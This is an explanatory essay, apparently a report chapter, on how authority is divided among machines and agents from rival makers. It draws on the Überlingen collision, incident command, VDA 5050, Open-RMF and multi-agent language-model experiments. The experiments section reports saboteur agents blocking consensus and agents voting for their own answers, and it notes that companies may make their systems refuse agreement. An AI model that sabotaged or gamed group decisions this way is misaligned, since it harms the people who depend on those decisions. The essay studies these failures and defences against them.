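These experiments restricted who could talk to whom and gave nobody the right to decide, so they are better evidence about the flow of information than about authority. Collecting three readings about the fire resembles Leavitt's symbol task, and a central member would probably do it well. Weighing a second fire against a crash at signals that aren't working is closer to Shaw's complex problems. But Shaw's open groups had no deadline like the 90 seconds, and they might have missed one even if they had finished sooner than a centralised group.

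In 1991, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas studied pairs of US Navy personnel in which one member had higher status. Under stress, the higher-status members became more receptive to their partners' views, contrary to the common worry that leaders under pressure stop listening. That is encouraging for the fire officer, but working in a pair in a laboratory is very different from handling an emergency in which several organisations are sending messages at once.

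### Aircraft on a collision course

The members can also agree on a rule before an emergency and apply it when one comes. Airliners do this with TCAS, a unit that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), explains that the unit recalculates the time to the closest approach every second. At cruising altitude, it warns the pilots of traffic up to 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an instruction, such as to climb or descend, when 35 seconds are left.

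Two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. Their units settle this without a controller:

1. A unit that identifies a threat picks the direction, up or down, that promises enough vertical distance.
2. It sends its choice to the other aircraft by data link.
3. A unit that receives such a message before it has chosen takes the opposite direction.
4. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one whose aircraft has the higher identification number switches.

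The tie-break works because every aircraft has a different number and both units apply the same rule to it. Several companies make these units, and their products can work together because they follow a common standard for the messages and the tie-break. The companies don't have to share the rest of their designs. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* admitted a newer family of units from November 2022, which must be able to coordinate with the older ones. (ICAO is the UN agency that sets international rules for aviation.)

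The problem is unusually well suited to a rule because neither aircraft gains from a collision, and it usually matters little which one climbs as long as the other doesn't. An arbitrary number is therefore a good tie-break. It would be a bad way to choose between cutting the power line and leaving it live, because those choices put different people at risk.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The main events, in UTC, were:

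| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:15 | One of Zurich's two controllers goes to rest at about this time, leaving the other with two workstations. Technicians are working on the radar system. |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev contacts Zurich at 36,000 feet. The Boeing is at the same height on a crossing course. |
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who then try 11 times to phone Zurich. |
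| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units warn their crews of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both begin to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, then tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS instructions. The controller, busy with a third aircraft, misses the message. |
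| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU found no sign of a fault in either TCAS unit. The two units had correctly given opposite instructions, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the other crew followed its unit.

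Either source of instructions would have worked if both crews had followed it, but they had no clear rule about which took priority. TCAS would have sent the Boeing down and the Tupolev up. Under the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at about 36,000 feet and passed roughly 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

The pilots also had other guidance, some of it conflicting. One ICAO document warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, while another let them use their best judgement. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS over air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual called keeping a lookout and obeying air traffic control the most important ways to avoid a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide said pilots must follow the system's instructions, but also called it a backup to air traffic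 control.

BFU recommended in October 2002 that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page for pilots, notes that ICAO did give TCAS precedence. BFU also asked for TCAS units that automatically report their instructions to controllers. The Zurich controller received no such reports, so he didn't know he was contradicting TCAS.

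Even with a clear rule, this kind of mistake has happened again. In June 2011 two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. C's software would be less likely to switch like this if its engineers had programmed the order of precedence. But somebody would have to decide that order, since the utility and the city might each program their own instructions to come first.

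### Joint aims and one head of operations

Emergency services often have to act together without a common superior. Many American agencies use the Incident Command System, which California's fire services developed after a disastrous fire season in 1970. When several agencies share responsibility for an incident, they can set up a unified command. Each agency sends a commander to the same command post, where the commanders agree on the aims and a single plan. One operations chief then directs the crews from all the agencies, while each agency keeps its legal authority.

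This approach uses consensus and a single command for different questions. In the wildfire, the fire service, the city and the utility would first agree how much risk of a second fire they would accept to keep the signals working. The operations chief would then use that answer to decide whether to cut the line, without reopening the argument with 60 seconds left. At Srebrenica, by contrast, the commanders were still weighing the town's safety against their soldiers' while the Serbs advanced.

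During the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, New York's police and fire departments ran separate command posts, and warnings from police helicopters about the state of the towers did not reach the fire chiefs. Better radios might have helped as much as a better command structure, so the case is only partial evidence for unified command.

Commanders in a unified command usually agree on a plan for the next 12 or 24 hours, which suits a long fire. For the power line, they would need to have formed the unified command before the flames came close. This arrangement lets them argue about their aims earlier, when there is more time, but it has no automatic way to settle the argument if they can't agree.

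### Cases nobody foresaw

A rule made in advance covers only the situations its writers imagined. The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and watched it happen on their radar screens. Their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, but they couldn't reach him because maintenance work had cut the direct telephone lines. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but BFU reports that they didn't consider it because the conditions for doing so were not met.

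TCAS also depended on both crews obeying it. Its software could reverse an instruction if circumstances changed, but the two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, and the Tupolev's unit kept issuing the instruction to climb. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, version 7.1 of the software added logic for such a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft manoeuvres against its instruction. In December 2011, more than nine years after the collision, the European Union adopted a regulation requiring the new version.

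An opponent can also exploit a gap in a rule. The UN's warning at Srebrenica promised air support if the Serbs attacked the blocking position, so they went around it. The UN's account suggests that the warning may have led them to think they could attack the town's defenders with impunity. Likewise, if C's software cuts the power once flames come within 200 metres, A could trigger the cut early by understating the distance.

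Many of these weaknesses appear only when somebody tests the rule. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated version 7.1 of the collision-avoidance software, designed to correct two potential safety problems in earlier versions. Engineers can run such software through very large numbers of simulated encounters because each involves a few aircraft and a short list of possible moves. The county could do the same with the rule for the power line, but its simulations would omit anything nobody had thought to include.

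Suppose the rule is to cut the power when flames are near and the road is clear. Both conditions hold, but a nursing home on the same power line is using its lift to bring residents down. Nothing in the data available to C's software marks the case as unusual, so it follows the rule and cuts the power. A fire officer who had heard about the nursing home could stop the cut, but only if the rule left time for a person to intervene.

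The companies could therefore divide the 90 seconds in advance. After 10 seconds to confirm the danger, A, B and C would have 30 seconds, or two rounds, to agree that the case fits a rule they have already accepted. The fire officer would then have 30 seconds to approve the result, change it, or decide alone if the three hadn't agreed. At second 70, C's software would carry out the order or, if none had come, a default the county had chosen beforehand. C's software should also show the officer which facts it had checked and which it had no data on, such as who else was using the line.

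## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The plan for the 90 seconds assumes that A, B and C can agree within two rounds and that discussing the case improves their decision. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions on groups of language-model agents, and to compare groups with an orchestrator to groups of equals. Most of these experiments use questions with a right answer, so they are better evidence about finding facts than about deciding who gives way.

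### An orchestrator or a discussion among equals

The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups that they organised in different ways. In the centralised groups, an orchestrator handed out work to three agents and checked what they sent back, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised groups, three agents debated as equals for three rounds. In the independent groups, three agents worked without any contact, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. (A hybrid version had an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents.)

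The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each group was limited to the same total amount of reasoning as a single agent, so it couldn't do better simply by using more computing. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

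| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| Planning in sequence | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |

On the sixth set, which involved working at a computer's command line, groups with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse than single agents.

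Judging by the agents' logs, the results may vary so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In the planning tasks, which come from the game Minecraft, an agent has to craft an object by completing steps in the right order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. In a group, an orchestrator would send one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the group used up its budget on messages.

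In financial analysis, groups with an orchestrator gained 80.8%, but groups of equals gained nearly as much and agents that never communicated gained 57%, so most of the improvement seems to come from dividing up the research. Across all six sets, neither kind of group was reliably better than the other or than a single agent. The average success rate was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for groups with an orchestrator and 47.7% for groups of equals.

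Responding to the wildfire involves both kinds of work. A, B and C can collect data on the fire, the traffic and the line at the same time, as the financial agents did. But checking an order, checking the line and opening the switch must happen in sequence, and C's software should probably do all three alone.

### How much errors multiply

Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator, 7.8 for groups of equals and 17.2 for independent agents. The researchers estimated these factors from traces, the logs of the agents' work, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors are not counts of wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence for a central check than they appear. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. For example, independent agents failed 63% of tasks overall and single agents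 failed 53%, a factor of about 1.2.

The trace-based measure also has just one value for each arrangement, which the researchers applied to all six sets of tasks. It is therefore hard to tell apart from anything else that differs between the arrangements. Once they controlled for other measures, such as the cost of coordination, it did not predict performance. (Groups with a high factor did do somewhat worse on tasks that single agents already handled well.)

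The breakdown by type of mistake is easier to interpret. The rate at which agents overlooked something the group had already established was 24.1% in independent groups, 11.2% among equals and 8.3% under an orchestrator. Checking the work appears to help a good deal, and it matters less whether a superior or a colleague does it.

### Predicting which arrangement works

Kim and colleagues consider their firmest result to be that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. The planning tasks fit this pattern, since single agents already succeeded at 57% of them. The command-line tasks fit it less well, because single agents succeeded at only 34% and adding an orchestrator still made results worse, but those tests had only 20 tasks for each combination.

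The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In a simple analysis, an effect as large as the one the researchers found would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. When they accounted for results from the same set of tasks being related, this rose to 10.5%. The result that clearly holds up is less surprising. Groups do better on the tasks that single agents do better on.

Their formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of the combinations held back for testing. They then tried it on web research with three newer models. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, and it was wrong each time. With GPT-5.2, groups with an orchestrator and groups of equals both scored 48%. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, groups of equals scored 50% and groups with an orchestrator 44%. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, groups with an orchestrator scored 48% and groups of equals 40%. Companies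 would have to test their own systems on the actual task to find out which arrangement suits them.

A group's structure also affects what can go wrong. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* applies ideas from distributed computing to this problem. When someone assigns the work in advance, agents seldom interfere with one another, but a slow agent delays every agent that needs its part. Agents that choose their own work can get around a slow one, but two of them may change the same file at once.

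### Failing to agree on a number

A group of equals has to agree before it can act together. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether AI agents can do this in a seemingly easy game. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short explanation, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

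If nobody lied, an ordinary program could solve this in one round by having every member adopt the lowest number it sees. The language-model agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, even though no agent was trying to sabotage the group. Most failures were timeouts, in which the group never reached agreement. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

The models were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The one with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 15.8% of runs and the one with 14 billion in 67.4%, so much larger models might do far better. But when the larger Qwen model's instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, it succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, even though none of the agents was malicious. Rival companies would have good reason to put such warnings in their systems' instructions.

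When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, even one made agreement rare. The saboteurs mostly kept the group from finishing, and hardly ever got it to stop on an invalid result. In the wildfire, a failure to finish would be enough to leave the line live.

### Filtering out the extremes

Anand and Pappas tried a remedy from the older theory of consensus. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, a simple program sorts them and removes the highest and lowest few. Suppose five agents propose 20, 22, 23, 24 and 49, and the program is set to protect against one dishonest agent. It removes one number from each end, so the honest agents see only 22, 23 and 24.

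The researchers tested groups of 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model from Meta, with varying numbers of saboteurs. In one set of trials with two saboteurs, the groups agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. With four, they agreed in three of ten without it and in all ten with it. A defender would seldom know the exact number of saboteurs, so the researchers also set the filter to discard six numbers from each end when there were fewer than six saboteurs. The groups still agreed every time, even with no saboteurs, a case in which unfiltered groups agreed in six of ten trials.

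These saboteurs were unusually easy to catch because their instructions told them to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest range. Like the Boeing 777's middle-value rule, the filter could also discard B's figure for the queue when that figure is the only accurate one, and it cannot help choose between two actions.

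The experiments suggest dividing the work so that language models interpret the situation and make proposals, while ordinary software counts the votes, enforces the time limit and announces the result. The group then doesn't have to rely on its agents noticing that they have agreed.

### Teams that ignore their expert

A group that agrees easily may still choose a poor answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied whether groups make good use of their most knowledgeable member. They had teams of four agents discuss each task for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In one task, which psychologists have long used with people, the team imagines it has crash-landed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The researchers gave one agent NASA's expert reasoning about the items and gave the others none.

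The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert agent's own. Telling the team which agent was the expert made no real difference, as the rankings still had 82% more error than the expert's. By contrast, Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts show the agents trying to compromise. In one discussion, the expert argued against moving a heating unit up the list, because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent conceded that the expert had a point, then proposed moving the unit to eighth place. Teams that compromised more made larger errors on two of the three psychology tasks, and teams that deferred to the expert made smaller ones. Larger teams also fell further short of their expert. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is part of the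 cause, but they didn't test this.

These were small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also gave mixed teams of stronger Anthropic and OpenAI models 100 questions from each of five standard tests:

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
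| Graduate-level science | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard exam questions | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, compares teams that didn't know who the expert was with the last column, the score of a group that always picked a member with the right answer if it had one. No real group could do that. The teams were only slightly behind the best single model, except in mathematics.

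Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers chose the expert for each question from the models' results on that question, which a real group wouldn't have. Companies A, B and C do know in advance that B's software has the traffic data, so they can keep their agents from bargaining over the queue by making B's figure for it binding unless somebody has evidence against it.

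### Voting and talking

The rule for ending a discussion also affects the quality of the answer. In 2025 Lars Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules, keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and rules that required agreement did 2.8% better on knowledge questions. More rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse, which counts against using all the available time to talk. However, in the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, a weak model gained a lot from reading a stronger one's reasoning.

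The decision rule may also explain an apparent conflict between two of the other studies. A single saboteur did great damage in the number game, but Pappu and colleagues found that one saboteur hardly affected their teams' rankings. They think the teams' habit of compromise dilutes bad advice as well as expert advice. Their teams also stopped after four rounds and counted votes, so a saboteur couldn't block a result by dragging out the discussion. The number game had no final vote, and the group failed if the honest agents' numbers still differed after 50 rounds.

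For the power line, this favours voting at a fixed time over talking until everyone agrees. A vote at second 40 always gives the fire officer something to approve or reject, even if it is only a record of how each system voted.

### Four developers' models in one group

In most of these experiments, all the agents in a group ran models from one developer. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the same group. No agent was in charge, and each could write a new answer or vote for an existing one at any time. A new answer interrupted the voting so that all the agents could reconsider. Once every agent had voted, the answer with a majority won, and the agent that had proposed it wrote the final version using ideas from the others.

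| | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Reasoning about stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 85.4% | 84.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| The group | 87.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |

The group had the best score on two of the three tests, but by margins that could easily be luck. In science, it beat Gemini by three questions out of 198. The group did come close to the best model on every test without anyone having to know beforehand which model that was. Somebody who had picked Gemini for its science score would have got poor results on the instruction-following test. The group's average was 81.2%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-5 alone, so anyone who already knew that GPT-5 was a good all-rounder would have gained little by running three more models.

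The group also missed many correct answers that its members had found. It got 25 of the science questions wrong, and at least one agent had the right answer to 16 of those. In about five cases, at least two agents did. One question was how many of several stars an astronomical instrument could detect. Claude's answer accounted for the fact that one star was so bright that it would overwhelm the detector. The other agents' answers did not, and the group chose a detailed but wrong answer from Gemini.

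### Names and running totals

By default, Tian and colleagues labelled the answers "agent 1", "agent 2" and so on, and hid the other votes from each agent until it had cast its own. They then changed one of these settings at a time on the science questions.

Showing which model had written each answer made three of the four agents vote for themselves more often. GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. Its answer won on 40.9% of questions, up from 29.8%, while Claude and Grok won less often. Ties rose from 14.1% of questions to 23.2%. In 43 of the 46 ties that occurred when names were visible, at least two agents had voted for themselves.

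This is some of the best evidence on whether systems from different developers can judge one another's work fairly. But each developer had only one model in the group, so the results don't separate a preference for one's own answer from a preference for one's own developer. A group with two models from each developer would make that possible. The agents also had nothing to gain by winning, yet in some cases they voted for themselves more than 80% of the time. Voting is unlikely to be less partisan when companies' liability depends on the result. If A, B and C each vote for their own proposal, there is no majority.

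When agents could see the votes as they came in, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Agents explained their votes by saying that an answer already had a majority. Following the majority made the groups settle faster, but it also gave more influence to the first voter, which in an emergency might be the system with the quickest connection. It also undermines the reason for having several votes, since the later ones are no longer independent judgements.

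Tian and colleagues measured how these changes affected the voting, so the figures don't show how much accuracy the groups gained or lost. Still, hiding the running total has almost no downside if everyone votes by the same deadline, and A, B and C would be wise to do it. Hiding names is more complicated. C's software must be able to identify B as the source of a queue estimate, because only B can measure the queue. The companies could label the data with its source and keep the proposals anonymous, but with two possible actions and three companies whose interests are well known, it might be easy to guess who proposed what.

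The group would also need a cut-off after which it accepts no new proposals. Restarting the vote for each new answer is harmless on an exam question, but with 30 seconds left it would let any member delay the decision.

Kim and colleagues tested one group that mixed developers, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 agents on web research. It succeeded on 17% of tasks, compared with 37% for an all-Gemini group. But GPT-5 directing a weaker OpenAI model succeeded on only 19%, and Gemini directing a weaker Google model on 18%, so the low success rates may come from having one model direct a different one, whoever made them. When different models from one developer debated as equals, they did about as well as groups made up entirely of that developer's stronger model.

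### When a leader helps

A leader may have a smaller role than an orchestrator, such as deciding when to reopen a discussion or proposing a shared goal. The evidence is sharply divided on whether this helps.

In one set of simulations, language-model agents managed a shared resource that they could exhaust by taking too much, and elected a leader from candidates who proposed their own agendas. Groups with elected leaders had a 55.4% higher welfare score and survived 128.6% longer than groups without them. These results don't separate the effect of the election from the effect of having a leader at all.

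Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, found that giving a group of agents a leader hardly improved on a majority vote. Each group consisted of three copies of one model with different instructions on how to reason. The groups answered questions about everyday knowledge, likely explanations and social norms, plus a mixture of all three. The agents first answered separately, and the majority of those answers served as the baseline. Then a leader, in the form of a set of rules, took over. One style of leader accepted good answers and sent weak ones back for revision. Another set a shared goal and gave each agent a different line to explore. A third checked for disagreement and decided whether to reopen the discussion or close it.

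The experiments tested three models on four kinds of task, giving 12 combinations. Leaders that accepted or sent back answers never moved the result more than 1.3 percentage points from the initial vote. Only one combination, Meta's Llama 4 Scout judging social norms, showed a clear gain from any style of leadership. Leaders that reopened discussions raised its accuracy to 51.3%, compared with 43.3% for agents that talked without a leader. Reopening discussions at random did not have the same effect, so the timing seems to have mattered.

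Kwak suggests that a leader helps only if the group's first majority is often wrong, further discussion can correct it, and the agents cannot correct it by talking without direction. He calls this a hypothesis because the case for it rests on that single combination.

The two studies' results may differ because their agents faced different problems. Kwak's agents all wanted the right answer. In the resource simulations, each agent could gain by taking more at the group's expense, and a leader could persuade the others to hold back. If so, a leader would add little when A, B and C disagree over facts they could settle by pooling their data. It might add much more when they agree on the facts and each wants somebody else to bear the risk. But the experiments were very different, and neither varied only how much the agents' interests conflicted.

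### Rival owners and real deadlines

Even when a group mixed models from different developers, the researchers wrote every agent's instructions, ran all the software and could read everything the agents wrote. Systems from rival companies would each have private instructions, and each company would lose something if the others got their way. The experiments leave out this conflict of interest, which is the main reason to expect trouble, so they probably understate how often such systems would stall, exaggerate or vote for themselves.

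The age and size of the models may bias the results in the other direction. Companies have since released more capable models than Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small models in the number game, and these may be better at recognising an expert or noticing that everyone agrees. But more capable models may also benefit less from working in a group. If there really is a threshold around 45%, single agents will pass it on more and more tasks. The remaining reason to involve several systems will then be that different companies own the data and the switches, which better models would not change in the wildfire example.

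Time was seldom a real constraint either. The number game allowed 50 rounds, which would take over 12 minutes at 15 seconds per round. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, groups with an orchestrator took an average of 27.7 turns and groups of equals took 26.1, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Some of those turns ran in parallel, so the difference in seconds would be smaller, but the researchers limited the amount of reasoning, not the time. An arrangement that is more accurate without a time limit could do worse than others if the answer had to arrive within a minute.

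A closer test would give agents from three developers separate data, conflicting private instructions and 60 seconds to decide. Researchers could then compare a controller, a majority vote and a rotating proposer on the same emergencies, counting late decisions as failures. Including cases where the best decision is unfair to one member would also help, because a company has the most reason to make its system refuse to agree in those cases.

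## How deployed systems from several makers divide authority

Machines from rival makers already share factory floors, hospital corridors and airspace. The people who arranged this had to decide who sets the goal, who gives orders, who may refuse them, and what happens when a machine loses contact with the others.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who gives orders | Who may refuse | If contact is lost |
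|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050, for factory robots | The site's operator | One central control system | A robot that can't carry out the order | The robot drives to the end of its approved stretch and stops |
| Open-RMF, for robots in shared buildings | The building's operator, through tasks for each fleet | Each fleet's own software, with a judge for conflicts | A fleet, by limiting what it offers | Robots carry on without knowing one another's plans |
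| ASTM F3548, for drones | Each drone operator | Nobody, across operators | A shared directory, if a new plan ignores existing ones | Existing plans stand, but nobody can add new ones |
| Agent2Agent, for software agents | Whoever requests a task | The requester, for that task only | The agent that receives the request | The task can continue, and the requester can check on it later |

### One controller for a factory's robots

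VDA 5050 is a common set of messages between a central control system, called the fleet control, and mobile robots that carry goods. The German car industry's association, VDA, publishes it with the machine makers' association, VDMA. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) contains the current version, 3.0.0, which companies may choose whether to adopt.

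The site's operator defines the routes and stations. The fleet control then sends each robot an order listing the points to pass and the stretches between them. The first part of the route is the "base", which the robot may drive straight away. It must stop at the end of the base unless the fleet control has released more by then. The rest is the "horizon", where the robot will probably go next, and the fleet control can still change it.

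The fleet control can't change the base after sending it. Wireless messages sometimes get lost, and a lost correction would leave the fleet control and the robot following different plans. The fleet control therefore has to plan as if the robot had already driven the whole base. It can cancel an order, but VDA treats cancellation as unreliable for the same reason.

The longer the base, the less freedom the controller has to redirect the robot. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second. If the controller releases 30 metres, the robot can keep going for 20 seconds without contact, but the controller can't count on redirecting it during that time. If the controller releases only 6 metres, it can redirect the robot after 4 seconds, but a 5-second network fault will bring the robot to a halt.

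A robot that loses contact keeps its order and drives to the end of the base, so it stops at a place the controller chose beforehand. Authority granted in advance still holds when the link breaks. The fire officer could likewise approve the cut before the flames reached the radio mast, on condition that the drones still reported the fire approaching the line.

VDA 5050 lists ten cases in which a robot must reject an order. For example, the order may be garbled, refer to a map the robot doesn't have, include a point it can't reach, or require it to lift a load higher than it can. The robot must report the reason, which helps a controller that can't inspect another company's machine. But all ten cases concern whether the robot can carry out the order or whether the order fits with earlier ones. None allows a robot to refuse because another robot should go first. If C's software refused to darken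 a road with cars on it, it would be making a kind of judgement that VDA 5050 leaves to the fleet control.

A person at the robot can take over from the fleet control. Switching to manual mode clears the robot's current order, and the fleet control may not send another until the mode changes back. In a separate "intervened" mode, a person steers while the robot keeps its order for later. The robot reports its mode in both cases, so the fleet control, unlike the air traffic controller at Überlingen, is notified when it isn't in charge.

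According to VDA (2026), version 3.0 is the first to account for the main characteristics of robots that plan their own paths. In some zones, such a robot proposes one or more paths, the fleet control decides which to approve, and the robot picks one of the approved paths. Other zones require permission to enter, which may expire at a set time. After withdrawing a permission, the fleet control must treat it as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal. Otherwise the fleet control might send a second robot into a space that the first hasn't left.

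Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* reports that in April 2024, eight robots from different makers transported goods around a 500-square-metre test field in Dortmund under one control system. The demonstration shows that VDA 5050 messages work across brands, but a small test field is much easier than a busy factory. VDA 5050 doesn't specify how the fleet control should choose between robots that need the same space, or who is responsible for safety, so the companies that set up and run the site must decide.

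### Negotiation between robot fleets

A hospital may have delivery robots from one company and cleaning robots from another, each with its own management software. ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF*, a presentation to robot developers, points out that different firms may also install and maintain them, so central command isn't always an option. With Open-RMF, open-source software for such buildings, each fleet keeps control of its own robots and shares their planned routes with the others.

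Suppose a delivery robot and a cleaning robot are about to enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. By the account in OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, a guide from the foundation behind the project, they would resolve the conflict as follows:

1. Each fleet's software reports where its robots expect to be, and when, to a shared traffic schedule.
2. The schedule compares the predicted routes, detects that the two robots would meet, and notifies both fleets.
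3. Each fleet submits the route it would prefer. It also responds to the other's proposal with a route that would accommodate it. The cleaning fleet might offer to wait 20 seconds, and the delivery fleet to take a detour that costs it 35.
4. A judge, which is a piece of software that the firm integrating the system has installed, picks the combination it considers best. If it minimises total delay, it will have the cleaning robot wait.
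5. The judge tells both fleets which routes to follow, and each fleet directs its own robot.

The negotiation therefore ends with a central decision, but each fleet has some influence because the judge can choose only among routes that the fleets have offered. The Open-RMF documentation page *Class StubbornNegotiator* describes a negotiator that accepts only certain waiting times and can ask other robots to keep further away. A fleet that claimed it could never wait might get its way more often, like the managers who exaggerate in the model of Alonso and colleagues.

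In an emergency, a fleet can force a negotiation by posting a route that conflicts with the others. The integrator can program the judge to always favour the urgent task. This lets a hospital set its priorities in advance and still leave the details of each route to the fleets.

Fleets also differ in how much control they give up. OSRF distinguishes four levels:

- full control, where Open-RMF chooses each robot's path;
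- traffic light, where it can only pause and resume the robots;
- read only, where it receives their positions and the other fleets have to avoid them;
- no interface, where coordination through Open-RMF is impossible.

A shared space can have at most one read-only fleet, meaning one that Open-RMF cannot direct to give way. All the other fleets must yield to it. With two read-only fleets, Open-RMF cannot make either move, and deadlock is nearly unavoidable.

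The shared schedule may fail. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over*, a user, JGUO006, reports shutting down the schedule, which a backup replaced, and then the backup's monitor. The robots still finished their tasks and started two new ones. A developer replied that this was intentional, so that a fault in the schedule wouldn't stop every robot. But the robots no longer had access to one another's plans, so if two of them met in a corridor, neither fleet could determine which robot it was in conflict with, or why.

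The developers made a similar choice for failed negotiations and came to regret it. In February 2025 another user, alex-roba, complained in *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns* that robots kept moving towards each other when the fleets couldn't agree. The developer who answered explained the original design. Robot makers had worried that Open-RMF would reduce what their products could do, so to win the makers over, the project had to supplement the robots' own navigation. The makers had also given assurances that their robots could avoid collisions by themselves, and stopping one robot might delay many others.

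The team changed its mind after gaining experience with the robots. According to the same developer, the robots often had blind spots or reacted late, and could resolve a conflict on their own only when they had plenty of room. It was also much harder for fleets to agree once their robots were face to face than when they were far apart, so letting the robots carry on caused more delays than it prevented. This is one developer's account and includes no measurements, but it is credible because it counts against the team's own design.

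Until it can replace the negotiation system, the team recommends marking trouble spots as zones that only one robot may enter at a time, with no negotiation between fleets. ROSCon's *OpenRMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large Scale Robot Fleets* describes a similar remedy for places such as charging points, where a reservation service assigns a robot a free place or sends it to a waiting point. The planned replacement for the negotiation system will require all the other robots to agree before a robot changes its plan. That is safer than moving without agreement, but as with any unanimity rule, one robot that fails to respond could hold up the rest.

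The project remains active. ROS Index's *rmf_traffic_ros2* lists version 2.7.2 of the traffic software, last updated in December 2025, and the Open Robotics forum has a roadmap, dated April 2026, for the next generation.

### Drones that follow shared rules

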